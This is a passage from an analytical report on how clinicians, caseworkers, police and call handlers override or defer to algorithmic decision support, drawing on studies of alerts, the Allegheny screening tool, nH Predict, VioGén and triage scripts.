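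Written reasons can also fail to distinguish right overrides from wrong ones. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, some students who wrongly overrode a correct alert wrote that the patient usually took the drug, or named the illness it was for. Some who rightly overrode a false alert wrote the same things. Others noted that the drug reference listed no such interaction, which at least showed what they had checked. Asking doctors on the form what evidence they consulted is therefore likely to be more useful than asking why they disagree.

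Free text is most valuable when it contains a fact that the software lacked. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,243 alerts from a randomised trial at 15 primary care clinics, which recommended treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts and had to choose a reason each time. Almost nine in ten reasons were plans to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

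The 98 typed comments were more varied. One read "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the recommended type of drug had caused the patient dangerous swelling. In others, doctors wrote that the patient had normal readings at home or did not have kidney disease. A hospital could use comments like these to correct the alert. But some doctors typed only "x" or "done", and one demanded an end to an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". The alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the chart.

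The comments are useful only if someone reads them, and large hospitals collect thousands. *Why do users override alerts?* describes an attempt at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to summarise 3,919 of them with a large language model. The researchers first had to remove blank entries, single characters, comments such as "ok", and some that appeared to contain passwords.

Doctors may find it harder to give useful reasons for overriding alerts based on AI. A doctor can dispute a rule about two drugs by citing the dose or the patient's history, but a risk score that combines hundreds of details offers no single claim to dispute. The doctor may be able to write only that the patient looks well. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* adds that the response to an AI alert depends on the model's uncertainty, how far staff trust it and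 who is accountable. It recommends that managers track reasons along with response times and later harm, instead of relying on the override rate. Even for the most serious alerts, the evidence for requiring reasons is limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have shown that requiring them for these alerts is feasible.

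### Justifying a prescription and justifying disagreement

The best-known success for written reasons comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports an 18-month study of 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The study covered visits for illnesses such as colds and acute bronchitis, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics.

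The researchers randomly assigned practices to receive none, some or all of three measures. One suggested alternative treatments, and another emailed clinicians a comparison of their prescribing with that of their best-performing colleagues. The third, called accountable justification, prompted any clinician who ordered an antibiotic for such an illness to type a reason. The reason appeared in the patient's record, where colleagues could see it. If the clinician typed nothing, a note that there was no justification appeared instead.

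With accountable justification, the share of these visits that ended in an antibiotic prescription fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. It also fell in the control group, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the researchers credited the written reasons with a reduction of about seven percentage points. The control group matters because in a smaller pilot of the same measures, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate for such illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year with no significant link to any of the measures. All the clinicians had completed a training module beforehand and knew they were in a study.

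The study by Meeker and colleagues does not show that requiring a reason would also improve decisions about automated advice. They asked clinicians to justify a treatment that medical evidence had already shown to be nearly always unnecessary for the recorded illness, whereas a clinician filling in an override form must justify disagreeing with software that may be wrong about the patient.

The difference affects which decisions a form deters. Suppose a form stops half of the good actions it applies to and half of the bad ones. If 98 of every 100 antibiotic prescriptions for colds are unnecessary, the form prevents 49 unnecessary prescriptions and one that the patient needed. Now suppose the form applies to overrides like those Slight and colleagues examined, 68% of which were appropriate. Of every 100 overrides, it prevents 34 appropriate ones and 16 inappropriate ones. The form could still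 be worthwhile if it mostly deterred careless overrides, or if the inappropriate ones were much more dangerous, but a hospital would need evidence of either.

Dropping an order is also safer when the drug is an antibiotic for a cold, because the patient usually loses nothing by going without it, whereas the patients in Strom's study needed the drugs they waited for. A clinician has to think about the patient's illness to justify an antibiotic, but may only have to find an acceptable objection to the alert to justify an override.

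Override forms could borrow an idea from Meeker's design. Clinicians wrote their reasons for colleagues who would later treat the same patient, so an empty or foolish reason could embarrass them. A code that nobody reads creates no such pressure. As with other reviews, though, clinicians may follow an official aid because that is easiest to defend.

### Workarounds and medicine cabinets

Staff can often avoid giving a reason. In Samal and colleagues' trial, a doctor who overrode the alert had to justify the decision, but one who clicked "remind me next visit" did not. Doctors chose the reminder for 15% of alerts, and in a tenth of those cases they deferred the alert again. Some were probably short of time, as Samal and colleagues acknowledge, but the button also let them dismiss the advice without explanation. A clinician in Meeker's trial could in principle have avoided the prompt by recording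 a different illness.

An exemption may also lead clinicians to give false reasons. Strom's alert let through any order that the clinician described as prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, and anyone in a hurry could have falsely claimed this. Clinicians used the exemption for only seven alerts. Most of those who still wanted the drug had to contact the pharmacy, which suggests that few were willing to enter a false medical reason to avoid a phone call.

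Automated medicine cabinets are computerised units that store drugs on the ward and control who can take them out. A nurse can normally take a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order, but an override function releases it sooner in an emergency. Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, reviewed 54 publications on the cabinets. In one of these publications, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warn that nurses often use the override when there is no emergency, and that this contributes to medication errors.

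A doctor who overrides an electronic prescribing alert disagrees with a program's advice, whereas a nurse who overrides a medication cabinet skips another person's check. Making cabinet overrides harder can protect that independent check, so a hospital has good reason to limit them to drugs that patients may need within minutes. The same restriction on overriding prescribing alerts would make it harder for doctors to act on their own judgement when they disagree with the software. Hospitals that report a single override rate for all their systems combine two actions that call for opposite policies.

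Dispensing cabinets can also encourage automation bias. Jung and colleagues cite a review in which Burton warns that users may come to rely too heavily on the technology and trust that it is working properly. A nurse who assumes that the open drawer holds the right drug may not read the label.

### Asking for reasons for acceptance

At the Harvard practices and the Saudi hospitals, doctors had to give a reason on the prescribing form only when they did not follow the advice. Samal and colleagues found signs that how doctors accept advice needs attention too. The order for the recommended drug was already ticked, and doctors could accept it without saying why. In four cases, a doctor seems to have signed such an order by mistake. One patient noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on a list of current medicines and wrote that they had never taken it. The doctor replied that there might have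 been a misunderstanding and cancelled the order.

Asking staff for a reason when they accept an alert, as well as when they override one, would make the paperwork equal, but the extra work depends on how often they accept alerts. It would have meant about 5% more entries at the Saudi hospitals, where staff accepted 5% of alerts, and about two-thirds more at the Harvard practices, where they accepted 40%.

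Reasons for acceptance could become boilerplate as easily as reasons for overrides, since anyone can write "as recommended". A factual question is harder to answer without checking. For the blood pressure alert, doctors could be asked for today's reading and any earlier reaction to the drug. A hospital could ask such questions about a random sample of accepted and overridden alerts and have a pharmacist compare the answers with the chart. This would take less time than requiring a reason for every alert, and it would show how often doctors accept wrong advice.

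## Supervisor approval and adherence targets

To get past a hard stop in a prescribing program, a doctor usually has to persuade a pharmacist. In other workplaces, staff need approval from their own supervisor, who may also be held accountable for how often the team departs from the software's advice. Some employers also set a target for how closely decisions must match the advice. The best evidence on supervisor approval comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault let researchers see how staff responded to wrong scores.

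### The risk score and the default

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. State law requires the county to investigate some of them, mainly those alleging abuse. For the rest, a call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Investigators visit the home and talk to people who know the family, and in severe cases a court may remove the child. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation.

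Since August 2016, staff have made these decisions with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool estimates how likely a court is to remove a child within two years if the county investigates (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). It draws on records of earlier reports, court cases, time in jail and contact with other county services. The screener sees the highest score for any child in the home, on a scale from 1 to 20. Screeners could look up these records before 2016 but had little guidance on how to use them.

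The highest scores make an investigation the default. In the tool's first version, the county labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal, but a supervisor could still approve a decision not to investigate. In a later version, screeners see "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number if the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger.

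The tool also has a low-risk default, which recommends not investigating if the score is below 11 and no child is under 12. Staff can still investigate without special approval. The county has changed these limits over time.

The extra step therefore applies only to decisions not to investigate. In the cost model, this is reasonable if leaving a child in danger is much worse than investigating a family needlessly. But it makes staff less likely to correct scores that are too high.

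### What staff did with wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family's history could be missing from the calculation. In other cases, information about the adults had changed after the screener ran the tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff had seen with corrected scores the model produced later. Most of the scores staff had seen matched the corrected ones or were close, but some errors were large enough to add or remove the "mandatory" flag.

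They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% for families whose corrected scores put them in the mandatory range, which shows that staff had begun to use the tool.

Staff were more likely to investigate families whose displayed score was too low than other families with similar displayed scores, which suggests they were not simply following the number on the screen. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. These decisions also seem to have been good ones, since more than half of the investigations of families whose scores were too low led the county to open a case and offer services, compared with 15% for the other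 families in that range.

Staff also overrode wrong scores when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. They investigated 66% of all the families that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. Supervisors approved the decisions not to investigate the rest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest staff could do this because they still had the call and the original records, which showed the history the tool had missed. Many had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed. People who join later may not have that experience, so the result might not last as staff leave.

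The supervisor's approval was also fairly easy to get, because supervisors already reviewed every recommendation. A nurse who has to find a doctor to override a sepsis alert has a harder time.

### Whether the flag led to needless investigations

Staff still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged families. To find out whether the flag was responsible, researchers have to compare these families with similar unflagged ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) makes this comparison in a second analysis of the same fault, adjusting for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation.

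The odds that staff would investigate were about 2.4 times as high when a report had a wrong flag and an inflated score. That would raise a 49% chance of investigation, the average for families below the mandatory range, to about 70%. When the county investigated wrongly flagged families, it was less likely to offer services or reopen an old case. Neither result met the researchers' strict test of statistical significance, because the tool had wrongly flagged only 41 reports. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the flag might have led to commission errors.

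This is compatible with the 2020 result. Staff seem to have noticed that something was wrong with some of the flagged reports but still given the flag some weight. The small sample also makes the earlier comparison less certain. If the 57% figure comes from about 41 reports, its margin of error is around 15 percentage points, larger than the gap between 57% and 66%.

The rise from 58% to 71% is weaker evidence that the flag helped than it appears. The fault left many families without a flag they should have had, yet Fogliato and colleagues found that staff investigated them as often as correctly flagged families. Most of the unflagged families still had fairly high displayed scores, which may have been enough to alert staff. The tool may also have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. The approval rule did not visibly increase investigations of the families it was meant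 for.

Both analyses have two other limits. The fault did not affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. Also, a corrected score is only what the model should have produced, and it may still be inaccurate for a particular family. Staff who can spot a missing criminal record may be less able to notice that a correctly calculated score is misleading.

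### Pressure not to override too often

The figures from the fault cover the tool's first 17 months. When the tool had been in use for about five years, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine of the county's call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Several felt pressure not to disagree with the score "too often". They had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk default.

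Nobody knew whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but some believed they had exceeded it in certain months. Some said they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Following the score in this way would be a commission error only where the score was wrong, but the worker's reason for following it would be the same either way.

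Staff also had to write an explanation each time they overrode the high-risk default. The tool's designers wanted the explanations to make staff reflect and to provide feedback on possible errors. Staff found writing them tedious, and several said the replies to their feedback only explained why the score was right. Some stopped giving feedback. Staff also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had, so the override rates from 2016 and 2017 may no longer apply.

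Staff probably did not think the score was wrong in many of the cases the county counted as overrides. The tool predicts events over two years, whereas screeners mainly want to know whether a child is safe now. One supervisor described high scores for teenagers reported only for missing school. Such a teenager may well have a high risk of removal over two years, but the supervisor may still be right that the report does not need an investigation.

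The override count can also miss disagreement. Some workers ran the tool with and without a relative to see how the score changed. One, who thought the type of allegation affected the score, did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them. Staff who keep a score below the limit in this way do not need approval, and no override appears in the statistics. The county had told staff little about how the model worked so that they could not manipulate it, but this also made it harder for them to judge when the score was wrong.

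Kawakami and colleagues studied 13 people and did not measure how often pressure changed a decision. Their evidence is still important because it reveals a deterrent to overriding that the records of the fault could not. A supervisor may readily approve an override for one report, but the monthly total of overrides makes both the screener and the supervisor reluctant to use them.

### Effects on families and the tool's present use

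A default can reduce unequal treatment if it leaves less room for each worker's habits or prejudices. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared reports from before and after the tool's introduction and found that it narrowed the gap in investigation rates between reports involving Black and White children by about three percentage points, from about 11. The change was concentrated among high-risk reports, where the default applied. Differences between individual screeners also shrank.

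They also measured errors by whether a child was later removed from home. Staff missed fewer high-risk children and needlessly investigated fewer low- and medium-risk families. The study could not separate the effect of the approval rule from that of the score, and removal is an imperfect measure because it depends on decisions by the same child-protection system. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that developed the tool.

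Fogliato and colleagues, using data up to 2017, found no clear change in the racial gap after the launch. But they found that the gap would have been 15 percentage points if the tool had decided alone, compared with nine when staff decided. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, also concluded that Allegheny's workers reduced the disparities in the algorithm's recommendations. A rule that made overrides much harder could remove that benefit.

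A risk score may be useful even without a default. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment by Grimon and Mills, child-protection workers saw a score for randomly selected reports, with no recommendation. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers had the score, perhaps because it freed them to concentrate on other details of the allegation. However, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that staff ignored middling scores and rarely changed a decision to match the tool.

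Allegheny County still uses its screening tool. The county DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it.

A lawsuit may bring the tool before a court. Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have intellectual disabilities, allege that the county took their daughter because of those disabilities. WPXI (2026), a local television station, reports that on March 31, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. According to NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes needless removals of children from their families, the family's lawyers say that a caseworker told the parents that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. This allegation is hard to reconcile with the county's procedure as Rittenhouse and colleagues describe it, in which caseworkers and investigators do not see the score.

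### The arithmetic of an adherence target

Staff in Allegheny County suspected there was a limit on overrides. An adherence target makes such a limit explicit. Unlike an override form, it brings no penalty for the first few overrides, but a worker who exceeds the allowance may lose a bonus, a good appraisal or a job.

Suppose a worker receives 100 pieces of advice a month, 10 of them wrong, and must follow at least 95. A worker who finds all 10 errors can correct only five without missing the target. If a software update raises the number of errors to 20, the same target leaves at least 15 uncorrected. A supervisor who had to approve each override could approve all 20 corrections.

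The target also affects checking. Once the worker has used all five overrides, finding another error helps only if they are willing to miss the target. Early in the month, the worker may let a doubtful case pass to save an override for a more serious one. This may be sensible if errors differ greatly in importance, but it also means a patient's or customer's outcome can depend on which cases came earlier.

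Like an override charge, an adherence target can still improve decisions if most overrides are mistakes. To set the target safely, the organisation would have to estimate how often the advice is wrong and keep that estimate up to date.

### naviHealth and the length of rehabilitation stays

The most serious reports of an adherence target concern naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth's Optum division bought the company in 2020. Its clients are insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need, for example in a nursing home after an operation, by comparing them with earlier patients.

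Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained the records of a patient named Frances Walter. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, was a separate company that had hired naviHealth. The algorithm had estimated a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before the insurer refused further payment, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate in asserting that she had recovered enough to no longer qualify for coverage. The records show that a doctor used the estimate when deciding about her coverage, but not whether the doctor would have decided differently without it.

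STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, and had tightened the target to 1% that year. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees, who said that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

A 1% margin on an estimate of 16.6 days is only about four hours. If the target applied to the average of a worker's cases, stays could vary more between patients, but longer stays would have to be offset by shorter ones. For example, 20 patients with an estimate of 16.6 days each would have a total of 332 days and a margin of 3.3 days. If one patient needed 10 extra days, the worker would have to cut almost seven days from the other 19 patients' stays.

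Such a target would also make the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If staff end coverage near the predicted date, actual stays will match the prediction even when patients needed more time. The insurer could then mistake the effect of its own rule for accurate forecasting. A fair test would need an independent judgement of when each patient was ready to go home.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict algorithm decides coverage. It says the algorithm is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. It also says that medical directors make the decisions to refuse coverage. They could do so even if the reported target existed, but a care manager who has to stay close to the algorithm's estimate may decide which cases reach a medical director, and when.

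*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, used insurers' own data to examine refusals of care after hospital. It found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, refused 10.9% of requests for approval of this care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. UnitedHealth said that the report misrepresented its clinical practices. The figures are good evidence that refusals rose, but they do not show that nH Predict or a target caused the rise. The subcommittee did not establish how much of it was due to predictive software and how much to human decisions.

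Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict to refuse care in breach of its insurance agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). In February 2025, a judge dismissed several of their claims but let the contract claims continue. These rest partly on plan documents that described clinical staff and doctors making the decisions. The case may therefore depend on how much freedom the staff and doctors actually had.

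The complaint's best-known figure, a 90% error rate, is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of members appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower than 90%.

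The parties in the lawsuit are still gathering evidence. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents the plaintiffs had requested in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May, the court reset the deadlines for evidence and for the plaintiffs' request to represent a larger class of patients.

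UnitedHealth then asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed on August 17, that the request came more than a year too late. At that point, the court had not decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage or whether managers had penalised staff for departing from it.

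If the reports about the target are accurate, the staff who met it may have followed a rule they disagreed with, as the nurse did when she drew blood after a sepsis alert she thought was wrong.

### Staffing software and quotas for using AI

A similar dispute concerns Timpani, a program used to schedule nurses at HCA Healthcare, one of the largest American hospital companies. Critics worry that such software takes staffing decisions away from people who know the patients, but HCA says its nursing leaders make those decisions. The AI Now Institute, a research group, opens its report on the subject with a fictional story, which is not evidence of what happens in HCA's hospitals.

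HCA's statement is about who has the authority to decide, and critics may accept it while still objecting to the limits on how managers can use that authority. A manager may be free to add a nurse to a shift but not do it because it would exceed a budget based on the software's schedule. To settle this, researchers would need to know how often managers change the proposed staffing, whether they need permission, and whether the changes count against them.

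In 2025 and 2026, some employers also set quotas for how much staff must use AI, but no published study appears to have measured whether these quotas make staff accept more wrong output.

### Overrides in one direction

Some organisations allow staff to override advice only if the result is more cautious. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack a current or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level, which affects how much protection the woman receives. The Eticas Foundation's *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reported that officers could raise the level but not lower it, and that they left it unchanged in 95% of cases.

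This is a stricter version of Allegheny's one-sided rule. Allegheny staff need approval to treat a family as less risky than the tool suggests, whereas Spanish officers could not lower the tool's risk rating at all. The ban prevents an officer from dismissing a high score out of carelessness or disbelief. But it also forces officers to accept high scores they know are wrong, which may take protection away from women who need it more.

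The rule lets officers raise a score that is too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, but it doesn't give them a reason to look for such mistakes. An officer who sees a low score may be reassured and stop asking questions, which would be an omission error. *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, *New York Times*, 2024) cites a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed. The system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk.

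Those deaths show that low scores could be wrong, but they don't show how often officers could have known. Far more women receive low scores than high ones, so many of the women killed could have had low scores even if the system ranked risk well. The 95% figure doesn't settle the question either, because an override rate alone cannot show whether officers changed the right scores. Researchers would have to compare the officers' changes with what later happened, allowing for the protection the women received.

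Poland's system for profiling unemployed people had an even lower override rate, although clerks could formally change its results. From 2014, job centres used a computer-based interview to put each person into one of three groups, which determined what help they could get. According to Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, clerks changed the result in 0.58% of cases. Explanations for the low rate included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the software was objective. Only the last is close to automation bias in the usual sense. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis.

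| System | Rule on overrides | Share of advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County, flagged reports, 2016–2017 | Supervisor must approve a decision not to investigate | 34% |
| VioGén | Officer may raise the risk level but not lower it | About 5% |
| Polish profiling | Clerk may change the group | 0.58% |

The Polish clerks had the most formal freedom of the three groups to override the system's advice, but they overrode it least often. The comparison is rough because the systems gave different kinds of advice and may have been wrong at different rates, but it suggests that a written right to override has little effect by itself. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account and the family's records, and a supervisor already reviewed each case. Clerks who hold short interviews, face long queues and worry about how their supervisor will react have less information to justify an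 override and more reason to avoid one.

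## Scripts and alerts in emergency call centres

Many emergency call handlers are not allowed to change the software's result, whereas Poland's job-centre clerks were allowed to but almost never did. The call handlers read questions from a screen, enter the caller's answers and act on the result, and auditors later score how they used the software. Employers have a good reason to require them to follow the software, since many have no clinical training. Other centres give trained staff an aid that they can ignore. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, one such aid changed very little.

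### From the first question to the dispatch code

English ambulance services use one of two scripted systems, the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS) or NHS Pathways. Both turn a caller's answers into a level of urgency.

MPDS first prompts the call taker to ask what happened, and then whether the patient is conscious and breathing. If the patient is neither, the call taker assigns a cardiac arrest code, which brings the highest level of response, according to *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*. Otherwise, the call taker picks the main complaint, such as a headache, and asks a set of questions about it. After enough answers, the software shows a code that combines a number for the complaint with a level of urgency, from ALPHA for minor problems up to ECHO for immediate threats to life. *Does the MPDS Over Triage*, from the international academy for emergency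 dispatchers (IAED), explains that the local ambulance authority decides which vehicles to send for each code.

NHS Pathways also starts with the most dangerous possibilities. According to NHS Pathways' *How it works*, the first questions cover consciousness, breathing, choking, fits, and conditions that callers often identify correctly, such as a stroke. A serious enough answer triggers an ambulance and ends the questions. Otherwise, the handler finds the main symptom on a picture of the body, and each answer determines the next question. The questions continue until the software reaches a result, such as advice to see a family doctor within a set time, or the handler passes the call to a clinician.

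*An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains that handlers ask questions until they reach a symptom they cannot safely rule out, and that this symptom sets the level of care. The result may therefore not reflect the most likely problem, and callers who give vague or exaggerated answers will tend to get a more urgent one.

### Who may depart from the script

At NHS 111, the English phone line for urgent problems that are not life-threatening, whether staff can depart from the NHS Pathways software depends on their training. Advisors without clinical training use it to answer most calls, but they can pass a complex call to a nurse or paramedic, who may reach a different answer from the software (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*).

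MPDS lets call takers raise the urgency level but not lower it, much as VioGén let Spanish police officers only raise a risk level. Braunschweiger's *Green vs. Yellow* gives the example of a patient with a mild headache who says that such headaches quickly make him lose consciousness. The software would put a mild headache at the ALPHA level, but this patient needs a CHARLIE response, two levels higher.

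Many employers forbid even upward overrides. Braunschweiger, who trains dispatchers to use the software, asks each class whether their employer allows these overrides, and the answer is "invariably" no. Braunschweiger would permit overrides within specific guidelines, provided that call takers record a reason and a quality team reviews each overridden call. The team could find these calls easily because the code for an override ends in a zero.

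Employers who forbid overrides can point to a study of one year of London Ambulance Service calls, which Braunschweiger also cites. Patients whose call taker had raised the level from CHARLIE to DELTA were not significantly more likely than patients left at CHARLIE to be in cardiac arrest or to need an emergency run to hospital. This suggests that call takers were poor at sensing which patients were sicker than their answers implied. But the numbers were too small to settle the matter, since the odds of an emergency run for patients whose level was raised could have been anywhere from about a third to more than twice the odds for patients left at CHARLIE.

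Some authorities also fix what a centre must send. ICEMA's *Medical Priority Dispatch Minimum Response Assignments for Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Categories* (2025), a Californian policy in force since November 1, 2025, states that centres "shall" dispatch at the level set for each MPDS code. Elsewhere in California, the County of Monterey requires a standard script for all medical calls but lets its medical director change the response to any code. The director can correct a code that regularly brings too many or too few vehicles, but changing the code does not help with one unusual call.

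### What an audit scores

Auditors enforce the script by listening to a sample of calls. *Telephone Triage Audit and Practice Development* (2025) is the policy for this at SECAmb, an ambulance trust in south-east England. Established full-time staff who perform well have three calls audited a month, which is at most 1.5% of their calls on the policy's assumption that full-time staff take at least 200 a month. New staff have six calls audited a month for their first six months, or five if nobody can listen live.

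An NHS Pathways call that scores below 86% in an audit is non-compliant, and the auditor then grades it by risk. A low-risk failure may involve several small lapses in a call that was "safe enough". The handler keeps taking calls and gets feedback when next available. For a high-risk failure, the auditor must alert a senior manager immediately. Staff who disagree with a failed audit can have two independent auditors score the call again.

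The audit scores how well someone handled a single call, so this is process accountability, and the 86% is not an adherence target. A handler who asks every question properly could score well even if the software then sends a healthy caller to hospital.

Clinicians are freer to reach their own conclusions than to skip the software. A clinician fails a live audit for not opening the software or not fully assessing the patient. The policy promises a "non-blame approach" because fear prevents learning, but failing an audit may still make staff wary of departing from the script.

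### Consistency, safety and over-triage

A script lets an employer staff a phone line with people who are not nurses or paramedics. NHS Pathways is used to assess more than 15 million calls a year, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. For *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care*, Pope, Halford and colleagues (2013) spent nearly 500 hours observing staff who used one such system in three English services. In the ambulance service, call handlers had 12 days of training on the software. Before the service adopted it, they had usually taken a name and address and sent an ambulance.

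The main objection to scripts is over-triage, giving callers a more urgent response than they need. How much a script over-triages depends on what it is compared with. Managers in Pope's study wanted the software partly to send fewer ambulances, and a cautious script may well achieve this where handlers used to send one to almost everybody. The same script can seem wasteful when compared with a nurse's judgement.

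Lewis and colleagues made the second comparison, using 972,221 NHS 111 calls about children in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017.

| Final advice | Clinician involved | Advisor without clinical training only |
|---|---|---|
| Care at home | 31% | 0.9% |
| See a family doctor or similar service | 45% | 73% |
| Go to an emergency department | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Ambulance | 2.4% | 5.3% |

The remaining callers mostly hung up before receiving any final advice.

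Clinicians do not seem to have achieved this by missing sick children. Among children whose parents were told to care for them at home, those whose parents got this advice from a clinician were less likely to go to an emergency department anyway. Those who did go were not significantly more likely to be admitted. Children in the clinician group were also less likely to enter hospital by another route within seven days.

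The size of the difference is less certain, because Lewis and colleagues could not assign calls at random. They adjusted for the type of problem and the child's age, but not for everything the advisor heard. If advisors mostly passed on mild but confusing cases, clinicians would seem less cautious than they were. The records also contain only the final advice, so they don't show how often a clinician overrode the algorithm.

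Two earlier studies that Lewis and colleagues cite come closer to counting overrides. In one, clinicians gave less urgent advice in 74% of the calls passed to them for a second assessment. In the other, family doctors reviewed calls in which the advice was to go to an emergency department, and chose a less urgent option in 73%. These rates show that clinicians often disagreed with the first assessment, but they don't show which assessment was right.

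Call takers using a less cautious script may also miss emergencies. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* describes a Swedish simulation in which 53 call takers each handled 26 calls, half with an established protocol and half with a new one. Over-triage was 37.9% with the established protocol and 28.6% with the new one. But call takers gave the highest priority to 82.6% of the most urgent cases with the established protocol and 54.0% with the new one. They chose the right priority in about half of all calls with either protocol.

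The IAED defends MPDS against the charge of over-triage by distinguishing a patient's risk from the eventual diagnosis, so a high-priority code can be right even if the patient turns out to be well. This is a fair reply about any single call, but it does not show that a centre has set its threshold correctly.

Software does not guarantee consistency, the other main argument for scripts. In the study *NHS Direct*, nurses at four centres with different triage software assessed 119 scenarios based on low-priority ambulance calls. Agreement between them scored 0.375, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement may come from the software and some from the nurses, who could influence the result.

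### How nurses reached the answer they wanted

NHS Direct was a nurse-staffed advice line that closed in England in 2014. For *Nurses’ views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct* (2004), O'Cathain, Sampson and colleagues interviewed 24 of its nurses at 12 sites. Managers required nurses to use the software whenever possible, and one nurse said that those who skipped it got their "knuckles rapped". Nurses could generally override the software's recommendation, but some sites did not let them make it less urgent.

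Most nurses wanted the software and called it a safety net for themselves and their patients. They also thought they made the decisions. With experience, they learned which questions each guideline contained, so they could choose a guideline, and a route through it, that led to the advice they already had in mind. One nurse described this as "somehow making the guideline work for you". The child-welfare screeners who adjusted what they entered did something similar.

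When a nurse steers the software in this way, the record shows no override, and an audit that checks only the final result might also miss the steering. A ban on less urgent advice may even encourage steering, because a nurse who is confident in such advice cannot give it openly.

Nurses can also agree with the software because they have absorbed its view. O'Cathain and colleagues found that nurses came to treat the script as their own knowledge, and one said that new staff used it "as a bible" for six months. Another admitted to "just going through the motions" when many similar calls came in, as during a flu outbreak. The first nurse may have learned something useful from the script, while the second describes a likely route to automation bias, but the call records could look the same in both cases.

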